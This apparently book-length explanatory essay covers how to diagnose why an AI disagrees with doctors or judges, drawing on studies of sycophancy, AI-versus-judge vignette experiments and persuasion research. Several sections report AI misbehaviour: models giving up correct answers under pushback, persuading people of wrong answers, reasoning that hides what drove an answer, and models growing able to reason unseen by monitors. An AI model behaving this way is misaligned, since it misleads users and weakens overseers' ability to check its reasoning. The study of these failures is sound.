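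Whatever the reason, such a shift in the threshold can mislead the doctors in either direction. An AI with a threshold of 0.25 might treat when told the probability is 0.20 because being told the number lowered its threshold to 0.15. The doctors would then wrongly conclude that it had first refused because it believed the probability was different. An AI that had only underestimated the probability might keep refusing because the number raised its threshold, and the doctors would wrongly suspect its values.

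To guard against this, the doctors should compare the AI's answers only across questions that state a probability. If the AI has said 0.05, they can stipulate 0.05 and compare its decision with the one it makes at 0.20. If it has already said 0.20, stipulating that figure corrects nothing, so a switch to treatment would mean either that stating the number had an effect or that the AI had not been acting on the probability it reported.

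The costs version has a similar weakness, since mentioning costs can change the AI's probability estimate. When Yamin and colleagues included costs in a request for a probability, the answers typically differed from the usual ones by 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 between repeats of the same request. To keep the estimate from shifting, the doctors can tell the AI to assume its own probability when they give it their costs.

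If these checks show that supplying a number has a large effect of its own, the AI's continued refusal is weaker evidence of value divergence. Suppose the doctors now expect the AI to keep refusing 60% of the time under value divergence and 40% of the time otherwise. After a refusal, the probabilities become 0.53 for error, 0.33 for value divergence and 0.13 for insight, so error is again the most likely explanation.

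### Models that give way to any objection

A change of answer proves little if the AI would have changed it for anyone who objected, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

Newer models still change their answers when given no new information. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave 1,391 medical cases to nine models and had another model play the patient. The patient sent three messages, none of which added clinical information. When the patient voiced mild doubt without naming another illness, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. For most of the models, a neutral follow-up question had the least effect of the approaches tested.

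High confidence in a diagnosis did not reliably keep models from abandoning it. MedGemma-27B, a model trained for medicine, abandoned 2% of the diagnoses it was most confident in after neutral questions and 27% after mild doubt. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 94% after mild doubt. The most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, still changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations where the patient insisted on a wrong but plausible illness. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these rates may not apply to models that reason before answering.

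GPT-5.6 Luna changed its diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations but adopted the patient's suggestion in only 15.7%. It usually moved to a third illness, so an observer could at least tell that the patient hadn't persuaded it. A choice between treating and not treating has no third answer, so an AI that abandons its refusal ends up giving the doctors' recommendation and appears to agree with them.

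How much an AI gives way also depends on the kind of objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. Much as in the five-version design, they replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback, which either asserted the opposite verdict or only questioned the answer. The models that changed their answers most under one type were not generally those that did so most under the other. GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than without pushback when a fairly confident user asserted the opposite, but only 5 points more often when a user mildly questioned its answer. The doctors should therefore try both "I don't think that's right" and "I think we should treat."

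They should also measure the effect of pushback on the disputed patient's case. In Huang and Zhang's study, that effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were divided than on those where they all agreed. An AI that advised against treatment in 18 of 30 runs will probably change its answer under pushback more easily than one that advised against it in 27, and a published average for the model would not show this difference.

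Some changes under pushback are corrections. On arithmetic problems, where the researchers knew the right answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. At least 84% of the replies reworked this way ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any work, and when the user asserted the opposite, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. So the doctors should read the replies to plain pushback and give more weight to a new answer if the model rechecked the patient's file and found a mistake than if it apologized and switched.

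The best remedy is to put the corrected figure in the patient's file at the start of a fresh conversation. The AI then has no earlier answer to abandon and has seen no objection. This also avoids the opposite problem, where an AI could keep refusing only because it had refused before. Huang and Zhang found that models stuck to an answer already in the conversation more often than their fresh answers would predict.

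The apparent source of a correction affects how often models accept it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small models a reference note with evidence against their wrong answers. The models' average correction rates ranged from 54% to 64%. When they presented the same note as the user's own opinion, the range fell to between 40% and 56%. The doctors should therefore enter 0.20 in the file as a finding, without indicating whose opinion it is.

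Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers when a user objected. On fact-checking questions, it gave way 33 points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often when given real evidence. An AI trained like this might ignore the doctors' figure and seem to have firm values. Stipulating 0.60 would help expose this failure, because even an AI with a threshold of 0.25 should treat at that figure.

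### When the AI offers a new reason

The AI may still refuse when told to assume 0.20, explaining that the infection is probably viral, so antibiotics wouldn't help. If the doctors correct that too, it may answer that the patient can easily come back tomorrow. This could go on indefinitely, so the doctors need a way to tell whether they are uncovering the AI's real assumptions or prompting it to make up new ones.

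If an AI gives a new reason after the probability is corrected, that reason can be genuine, because other facts are still in dispute, such as how well treatment works. An AI that believed from the start that the infection was viral would have had two grounds for refusing and may have mentioned only the first.

The doctors can prepare for this by asking the AI for every fact its recommendation depends on before they correct anything. They should ask in several fresh conversations and combine the lists, then stipulate agreed values for all the disputed facts at once. If the AI mentioned a viral infection in many of the original runs, that belief is a plausible cause of its refusal. If the idea appears only after the doctors have removed the AI's first reason, it is more likely a defence of a conclusion the AI had already reached. They should still check it, because a late reason may be true.

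Setting the number of rounds in advance also helps, because otherwise the doctors would be tempted to stop as soon as the AI gave the answer they wanted. Suppose they allow two rounds, and the AI refuses after both, with a new reason each time. They can record that correcting the facts they knew about did not change the answer. This is some evidence of value divergence, but it also fits an AI that is rationalizing a mistake.

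### When the stated reason was never the cause

An AI may cite a probability of 0.05 even though it would refuse to treat at any probability, perhaps because it has learned a general rule against antibiotics for coughs. Correcting the 0.05 would then not change its answer, and the doctors might blame its values even though the premise they corrected played no part in the decision.

There is some evidence that the reasons models give can fail to match their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some gave justifications typical of an advanced stage of moral reasoning for choices typical of a lower one. In an experiment, Huang and Zhang replaced a model's earlier answer with the verdict alone, with a verdict and a rationale, or with a verdict and filler of the same length that contained claims of careful thought but no argument. Where a rationale made the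 model more resistant to pushback, the filler had much of the same effect, so the content of the argument apparently contributed little.

To find out whether the probability matters, the doctors can compare the AI's answers at 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. If the AI refuses every time, they should set aside the reason it gave and look for another, such as an instruction from the hospital. They can also give the AI their 9-to-1 ratio and ask again. If it refuses at 0.20 without the ratio but treats with it, that change is better evidence of value divergence than the refusal alone, because the ratio is the one thing that would differ under value divergence.

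The most demanding version supplies both numbers and removes the patient's file, so the AI can't rely on its own estimate. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.5 on artificial problems. The model received a probability and the penalty for each mistake, but not the data behind the probability. It always chose the action the numbers implied when it used a medium amount of reasoning, and did so 87.7% of the time with no reasoning.

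A reasoning model that refuses to treat at 0.20 under a 9-to-1 ratio is therefore unlikely to have made an arithmetic error. It may be rejecting the doctors' weights or following a rule that overrides them. With reasoning switched off, an arithmetic error is a realistic possibility, so the doctors should turn reasoning on before concluding anything about values.

### When the disputed premise is a value judgement

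In an ethical dispute, the premise that divides the two sides may be a value judgment rather than a fact. Suppose the AI recommends ending treatment for a dying patient because continuing would be futile, and the doctors want to continue. If they tell the AI to assume that treatment isn't futile and it then recommends treatment, they have learned very little. "Futile" already means something close to "not worth doing", so they have told the AI to assume their own conclusion.

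The doctors can get further by replacing "futile" with the facts behind it: the chance that the patient lives another month, how much pain to expect, and what the patient has asked for. Both sides then take the same answers as given and decide again without using the word. If the AI now agrees to continue, the dispute was about one of those facts. If it doesn't, the remaining difference is probably one of attitude. Some words are hard to replace with facts alone, as Putnam argued about "cruel", and even "severe pain" involves a judgement. The doctors can reduce the role of judgement by describing what the patient will be able to do and how often the pain will interrupt sleep, though they may never remove it entirely.

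Stipulating values is harder than stipulating facts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 research that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their verdicts on particular cases. An AI might accept an instruction to respect the patient's wishes and then decide as before. A more concrete instruction makes this less likely, such as "If the patient has asked to continue, treat another month of life as a benefit even with severe pain."

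Ethical questions also need a separate test of pushback. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) recorded eight models' answers to 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented an argument for a position one to six points away. Most models moved readily towards nearby positions and much less towards distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position four or more points from its own in 157 trials, though the models' answers still drifted in the proposed direction. On 17 factual questions, distance made no significant difference for three of the four models tested.

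An AI that holds firm on medical facts may therefore still give way on an ethical question, especially if the doctors' position is close to its own. If their position is far from its own, that distance alone could explain why it resists. The doctors should measure how the AI responds to pushback on the ethical question itself, using a control argument for a different conclusion that is about as far from the AI's answer as theirs is. If correcting the patient's prognosis moves the AI much more than the control argument does, the prognosis probably mattered to its answer.

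## Varying one consideration at a time: AI models and federal judges

When no later event will show whether a verdict was right, as with a court's decision to free a remorseful defendant, a reviewer can still use a factorial vignette to find out which facts change an AI's verdict. In this method, researchers write a version of a short written case for every combination of the features they want to study, keep everything else the same, and compare the verdicts.

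Suppose an evaluator writes four versions of the pneumonia patient's file. The white-cell count, a blood test for infection, is either normal or raised, and the patient either says nothing about antibiotics or would rather avoid them. The AI judges each version 30 times, and 80 doctors judge one version each. The figures are illustrative.

| White-cell count | Patient's wish | AI treats | Doctors treat |
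|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None stated | 20% | 50% |
| Normal | Avoid antibiotics | 10% | 45% |
| Raised | None stated | 80% | 95% |
| Raised | Avoid antibiotics | 30% | 90% |

A feature's effect is the average change in the verdict when only that feature changes. For the AI, the effect of the patient's wish is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(10 - 20) + (30 - 80)] = -30 \text{ percentage points}$$

For the doctors it is −5 points. The blood test moves the AI by 40 points and the doctors by 45, so they respond to the test about equally, but the AI responds far more to the patient's wish than the doctors do.

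The evaluator compares verdicts only with other verdicts, so they don't need to know who had pneumonia. Each doctor reads one version, chosen at random, because a doctor who read two would notice what had changed. An AI can judge each of the four versions in a separate conversation. Unlike an instruction to assume a fact or a cost, the changed detail doesn't reveal what the evaluator is testing.

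An effect can still mislead because its size depends on the other facts of the case. The patient's wish moves the AI by 50 points when the count is raised but by only 10 when it is normal, because the AI seldom treats patients with a normal count anyway. When the other facts strongly favor one decision, even an important consideration can seem to have no weight. An effect can also mislead because a feature may change the AI's beliefs about the case. If the AI takes the patient's wish as a sign of an earlier bad reaction to antibiotics, the 30 points partly reflect a belief about side effects rather than respect for the wish.

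### The war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran of the University of Chicago Law School used this method to compare an AI with judges. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's verdicts, and sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern.

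Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran the original experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave the judges 55 minutes to decide whether to uphold or reverse the conviction in a lightly altered version of a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was what counts as aiding and abetting war crimes. One defendant was a regretful, conciliatory Croat and the other a hateful, nationalist Serb, a difference with no legal bearing on guilt. The rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants, but the precedent had no detectable effect.

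Spamann and Klöhn later ran the same experiment with 91 students at elite US law schools and reported the results in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). Like GPT-4o, the students responded strongly to the law and not to sympathy.

"No detectable effect" is weak evidence of no effect with 31 judges, because only 15 or 16 of them saw each version of a feature. If a precedent raised the share of convictions upheld from 60% to 80%, a study of that size would fail to detect the effect about three times in four. The precedent for reversal was also weak. It defined aiding and abetting in terms that would have cleared the defendant, but the earlier decision did not depend on that definition. A careful lawyer could reasonably give it little weight, so it is unclear whether the judges departed from the law or whether GPT-4o was correct to respond to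 it so strongly.

A larger experiment answers part of this objection. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) gave the case to 299 judges in seven countries. Outside the United States, some judges received a much stronger precedent for reversal, a disguised ruling on exactly the same facts. The effect of precedent was still barely detectable, and the researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effect of the defendant's legally irrelevant traits.

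The sympathy result has a different weakness, because the two defendants differed in nationality, remorse and political attitude all at once. We can't tell whether the judges were moved by remorse, which one might call mercy, or by nationality, which would be prejudice. An experiment that varied remorse and nationality separately could distinguish the two.

"Affected by precedent" is ambiguous for GPT-4o too. It may have applied the earlier court's reasoning or copied the outcome of whatever case it had just read. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a design that could separate these explanations. Models decide whether to approve a request under a written policy after seeing past cases marked "approve", marked "deny" or unmarked. In some versions, the past cases belong to a different request under the same policy. If these cases influenced a model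 as much as relevant ones did, the model would be giving little weight to relevance. Another control tests whether the search itself has an effect by telling the model that a search found no similar cases. Approval was 53.6% with the empty search and 55.6% with no search, a difference well within chance.

### Attempts to make GPT-4o judge like the judges

Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. In some prompts they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in others they told it to take sympathy into account. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reported "little success" with these prompts, and the revised abstract reports no success.

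A summary of the study, which Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited, concludes that the tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The only evidence Posner and Saran offer for this in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* is the failed prompts, which show that a few instructions didn't work on one older model. Further training might have worked, and so might a case with evenly balanced precedents, which would have left more room for sympathy.

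### What the difference could mean

One reading is that the judges made a mistake and GPT-4o did what they had sworn to do. The defendant's character was irrelevant to whether he had committed a crime, and judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings towards the parties, as Rachlinski (2015) notes in *Heart Versus Head*. The judges' written reasons did not mention his character, so either they did not know it had influenced them or they did not think they could defend it as a reason.

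Posner and Saran instead argue, in a passage quoted by US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025), that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results. They add, in an argument that Norton reports "cracked us up", that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals.

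The argument based on the students is weaker than it looks. Professionals may be better judges than students because they know how to assess evidence or run a trial, for example, and not because a defendant's character can sway them. Students also aren't always the more legalistic group. Temple Law School's *Faculty Scholarship* describes an experiment in which 253 judges and 284 law students interpreted statutes in cases designed to engage their cultural values. Those values influenced the students' answers but not the judges', so an AI that stuck to the statute would have resembled the judges.

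Perhaps neither side made a mistake, and they disagree about what a judge should do. A formalist thinks a judge should apply the law as it stands, whoever is in court. Someone else may think a judge should sometimes soften the law when it would produce an unjust result. The two would disagree in attitude even if they read the precedent the same way. Posner and Saran write that whether the AI is the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions that legal philosophers have failed to settle for centuries.

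Testing a thousand more judges would give a more precise estimate of how much sympathy influences their decisions, but it could not show how much it should. The standard for that has to come from outside the experiment, whether from the judicial oath, a theory of justice or the legislature.

### A case with a clearer legal answer

Reasoning errors are easier to tell from differences in values when the law supplies the standard. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a hypothetical car accident. They varied three features of the case. The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, the place of the accident and the parties' shared home state varied between Kansas and Nebraska, and either the injured plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

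Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, a court would apply Kansas law under the rule, but usually Nebraska law under the standard.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

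A coin would score about 50% on a choice between two states, but the judges weren't necessarily guessing. The experiment balances its versions, so a judge who always wanted full compensation for the victim would also be right about half the time. Comparing the versions separates these possibilities. Here are two illustrative ways for 61 judges to score 52%:

| | Correct when the law allows full compensation | Correct when the law caps it | Correct overall |
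|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who make random slips | 16 of 30 | 16 of 31 | 32 of 61 |
| Judges who favour victims | 24 of 30 | 8 of 31 | 32 of 61 |

Random slips should favor each party about equally often. A consistent tilt towards one party looks more like a preference about results, although a false belief, such as not knowing the cap existed, could also produce it.

The real judges showed signs of both. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, the researchers' summary posted by Lutzi (2023), reports some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. An earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021), reports that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. But judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard also tended to reach the result that the older place-of-accident rule would give, which is harder to explain as concern for victims.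 Posner said in a 2026 lecture that some judges also made factual or legal errors. Federal judges ordinarily have clerks to research a technical question like this, so some of these errors may reflect the conditions of the experiment.

Sympathy had a large effect in the war-crimes case but no detectable effect here. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume from the earlier 31 judges that judges respond to sympathy in general.

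*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error but acknowledges that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it grants. The Wyoming versions are therefore the better test. A judge who chose the wrong state in those versions either misunderstood a simple rule or declined to follow it. GPT-5's perfect score in the South Dakota versions could mean that it weighed the contacts with each state correctly every time, or that it treated a flexible standard as if it were a rule.

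GPT-5 was therefore right about what Wyoming law required, and many of the judges were wrong. Its perfect legal score doesn't show whether a court should follow that law when doing so leaves an injured person with less money.

### Learning from the official record

Posner later suggested in an April 2026 lecture that the models' formalism comes from learning the "official story" of law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Published opinions contain the formal reasons for decisions but not the motives and institutional pressures that also shaped them. A model trained on opinions would learn how judges justify their decisions but could learn an inaccurate account of how they reach them.

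The war-crimes experiment shows how such a record could form. The defendant's character strongly influenced the verdicts, yet the judges wrote about precedent and policy. Anyone who learned only from those opinions would conclude that precedent decided the case. Law professors study opinions for a living, and those whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed beforehand wrongly predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's traits. Law students also learn largely from published opinions, which may be why GPT-4o's pattern matched theirs.

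On this explanation, the biased record could lead to either a reasoning error or a difference in values. The AI has made a reasoning error if it is trying to decide as good judges do but has a false picture of how they decide, whereas its values differ if it has come to treat the official story as the right way to judge.

Posner and Saran's prompts give some evidence on whether GPT-4o had a false belief about how judges decide or a formalist standard of its own. When they asked it to predict a panel's ruling, it still gave formalist answers, which suggests that it had the wrong picture of judges. When they told it outright to consider sympathy, it refused to give sympathy any weight. A false belief about other judges isn't enough to explain that refusal, so GPT-4o seems to have had both. GPT-5's perfect score doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because an AI that had learned the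 official story of how judges decide and one that simply understood the law would both apply the rule correctly.

Newer models may be better at predicting what judges do. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, forecast every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, although the usual measures overstated their performance. If a model can forecast judges' decisions accurately but still decides cases differently, the difference isn't due merely to a lack of information about what judges do.

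A reviewer could test this by asking an AI, in separate conversations, how it would decide a case and how most judges would decide it. If the AI is wrong about the judges, the reviewer can add figures on how judges decided similar cases and ask both questions again. If the AI corrects its answer about the judges and changes its own verdict to match theirs, the false belief probably caused the disagreement, provided the AI isn't just deferring to the majority. If only its answer about the judges changes, the AI has a different standard for judging.

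Medical records may have the same gap. An emergency doctor who gives antibiotics "to cover" a possible pneumonia may write only "pneumonia" in the notes, because the form asks for a diagnosis. An AI trained on those notes would miss that doctors also treat many patients who probably don't have pneumonia. It could learn to recommend antibiotics only when the probability of pneumonia reaches 0.25, while the doctors prescribe them at 0.10. Doctors can check for this by asking the AI what share of patients with a particular set of symptoms and test results their colleagues would treat, then comparing its answer with the hospital's prescribing records.

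## Weighing the AI's explanation for its conclusion

Most doctors who disagree with an AI will start by asking it why. Suppose it replies that the patient's white-cell count is normal, the fever is falling, the shadow on the X-ray looks like an old scar, and needless antibiotics do harm. The reply is clear and medically sound, and several of the doctors waver, but a fluent model can argue well for a mistake, an insight or an unusual weighting of harms. An explanation is evidence for one cause of the disagreement only to the extent that it is more likely under that cause than under the others.

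Suppose the doctors judge that the AI would give an explanation this convincing 70% of the time if it had made a reasoning error, 80% if its values diverged from theirs, and 90% if it had superior insight. (All numbers for this patient are illustrative.) With starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the probability of insight becomes

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.9}{0.60 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.135}{0.755} \approx 0.18$$

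The same calculation gives about 0.56 for error and 0.26 for value divergence. Reading an excellent argument should hardly have changed the doctors' minds about what caused the disagreement.

An unconvincing explanation would be more informative. On the same assumptions, the AI would give one 30% of the time after an error but only 10% of the time after an insight. An unconvincing explanation would therefore lower the probability of insight from 0.15 to 0.06 and raise the probability of error to 0.73.

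Asking for more arguments doesn't help much, because they all come from the same model, and whatever lets it write one good argument for a wrong answer will probably let it write ten. Treating ten good arguments as independent evidence would wrongly raise the probability of insight to 0.54. The doctors would do better to ask the AI, in a fresh conversation, to argue for treating this patient. If that argument is just as convincing, the AI's argument against treatment deserves almost no weight. A model that changes its answer under pushback may well produce a good argument for whichever answer it ends up with.

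### How well people tell true arguments from false ones

The likelihoods above are guesses, but researchers have measured something close to them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In one experiment the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and on the final question the adviser always argued against the person's answer. GPT-5 won people over 78% of the time when it defended the right answer and 63% when it defended the wrong one. Human advisers won people over 65% of the time with the right answer and 33% with the wrong one.

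Dividing the first figure in each pair by the second gives the factor by which being convinced should multiply the odds that the adviser is right. That factor is about 2 for a human's argument, 1.2 for GPT-5's, and 1.3 for the illustrative 90% and 70% in the pneumonia case. The experiment was too small to establish that AI and human advisers differ in this way, and the researchers had instructed GPT-5 to persuade, which a hospital would not do.

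People did learn to distrust a bad adviser if someone told them the right answer after each conversation. In one version, the final question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row talked 21% of them out of the right answer, compared with 67% for an AI that had been right each time. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors often lack this feedback, because a patient's recovery after treatment seldom shows whether the diagnosis was correct.

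The participants who knew they had a bad adviser still couldn't tell whether it was incompetent or had a different aim. On a seven-point scale, those whose AI had been wrong every time rated honest error at 5.7 and the true explanation, an instruction to mislead, at 5.9. These were students judging a chatbot after five short conversations, but they had both the arguments and the correct answers.

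Factual detail is not a sign of accuracy either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with checkable claims. Most of the claims were reasonably accurate, but the most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the least accurate ones. A reader who judges an explanation by how many facts it contains, without checking them, may therefore trust the least accurate explanations most.

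### What an explanation does to the reader

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but no style made their decisions more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style, which was full of exaggeration, worked no better than the neutral one, so readers can't guard against the effect just by watching for persuasive language.

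*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a somewhat better result. Explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore made better use of the AI overall, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

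The value of a general increase in acceptance depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the experts. If it is right only a fifth of the time, as in the earlier estimate for factual disputes, pushing doctors to accept its advice will mostly make them accept errors.

Expertise doesn't fully protect against this. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a score of 5 out of 10. The sheet marked every answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out that the fair score was 8 in some versions and 2 in others. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave marks 22% further from the fair score than those who thought it came from a colleague.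 When it was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference.

The 22% is a regression estimate. The raw averages differ by less, at 1.39 points from the fair score when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as an AI's. The study varied only the label and gave no explanation for the score, so it measures how much authority an AI has without an explanation. The teachers who deferred most were young, highly educated and confident with technology, and a hospital might well pick similar people to supervise its AI.

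### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

An AI's explanation may be true in every detail and still not describe what produced its answer. For example, the AI may cite a patient's white-cell count when it refused to recommend antibiotics because of the hospital's instruction to cut their use.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers use hints to test its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what drove the answer. They ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a note suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study by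 Young that measured faithfulness at 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

These rates determine how much the doctors can infer from an omission. Suppose they put the chance that the instruction about antibiotics drove the refusal at 0.30, and the AI's reasoning doesn't mention it. If the model mentions such influences 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.26. If it mentions them 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.04. A hospital can estimate the rate for its own model by adding the instruction to some past patients' files and counting how often the reasoning mentions it in the cases where the decision changes.

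Published rates are hard to carry over from one study to another because they depend partly on the program that decides whether a piece of reasoning has acknowledged the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines this problem. The reasoning can also differ from the answer that the user sees, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) discusses, so doctors who can open the reasoning should read it as well as the final explanation.

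Before 2025, researchers traced polished but wrong explanations mainly to training on human ratings, which rewards the answers people like, including wrong answers whose faults they miss. Developers have since relied heavily on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. These rewards remove the incentive to please a rater but give the model no reason to report its reasoning honestly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 finding that this kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

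Written reasoning may still be a better guide on hard problems than the hint studies suggest. A model can pick up a hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation is much harder to do that way. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, argued in a 2025 post that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in the sense those studies measure.

That defense is getting weaker as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A hospital that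 pays for access to a closed model can't look inside it, so it would have to rely on what the developer reported.

### Reasons that appeal to the reader's own values

Explanations can also make value divergence harder to notice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

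- **Same decision, same value.** Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- **Same decision, different value.** Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- **Different decision, same value.** Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

People chose which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma. In 40% of cases, they picked the one that argued from their own values for the opposite decision. They picked the one that matched both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%.

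The third reply is possible because the same value can usually support more than one decision. An AI that counts a miss as only three times as bad as needless treatment can truthfully explain its refusal by saying that doctors should avoid harming patients. The panel agrees with that principle but disagrees with the AI about how much one harm counts against another, which the explanation leaves out. Doctors who look through the AI's reasons for a value they don't share, such as saving the hospital money, will find none and may conclude that the dispute must be about facts.

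Park and colleagues tested only which adviser people wanted to ask, not whether they noticed such a difference. Some may have liked hearing the other side. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have already agreed with the opposite recommendation. The preference faded when people chose advisers for new tasks, and the share who wanted no AI adviser rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% when the AI would act on their behalf. People may scrutinize an adviser's decisions more closely when those decisions will take effect without their involvement.

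The doctors can look beyond the shared principle by asking the AI how many needless courses of antibiotics it would accept to prevent one missed case of pneumonia. Models' stated tradeoffs have been a poor guide to the tradeoffs their decisions imply, so the doctors should compare the answer with the AI's decisions about other patients.

### The danger of dismissing good arguments

A hospital that ignored the AI's arguments altogether would lose some useful insights. On the figures above, in 100 disputes with the same starting odds as this one, the AI would explain itself convincingly in about 76, and in about 14 of those it would have seen something that the doctors had missed. Doctors who accepted every convincing explanation would keep those 14 insights but also accept 42 errors.

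Agarwal and colleagues found in an experiment that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent.

An AI's arguments carry some information for people who know the subject. Jones and colleagues looked at questions that participants had answered confidently, with no feedback given. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. There was no such difference when the AI only stated its answer. The discussion apparently helped people recognize true claims, though this result was exploratory.

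The doctors can keep most of the benefit by treating the explanation as a list of things to look up. If the explanation is that the shadow is an old scar, having an old X-ray of the patient to check matters much more than the quality of the argument.

### Checking the steps and finding an opponent

An explanation is more useful if a reader can check each step without relying on the others. If an AI cites a white-cell count and a fever, for example, the reader can check the first in the laboratory report and the second on the nurses' chart. Checking steps one by one also helps readers avoid the common mistake of overestimating how reliable a long argument is. If an argument needs five steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 77% chance, even though no single step looks doubtful.

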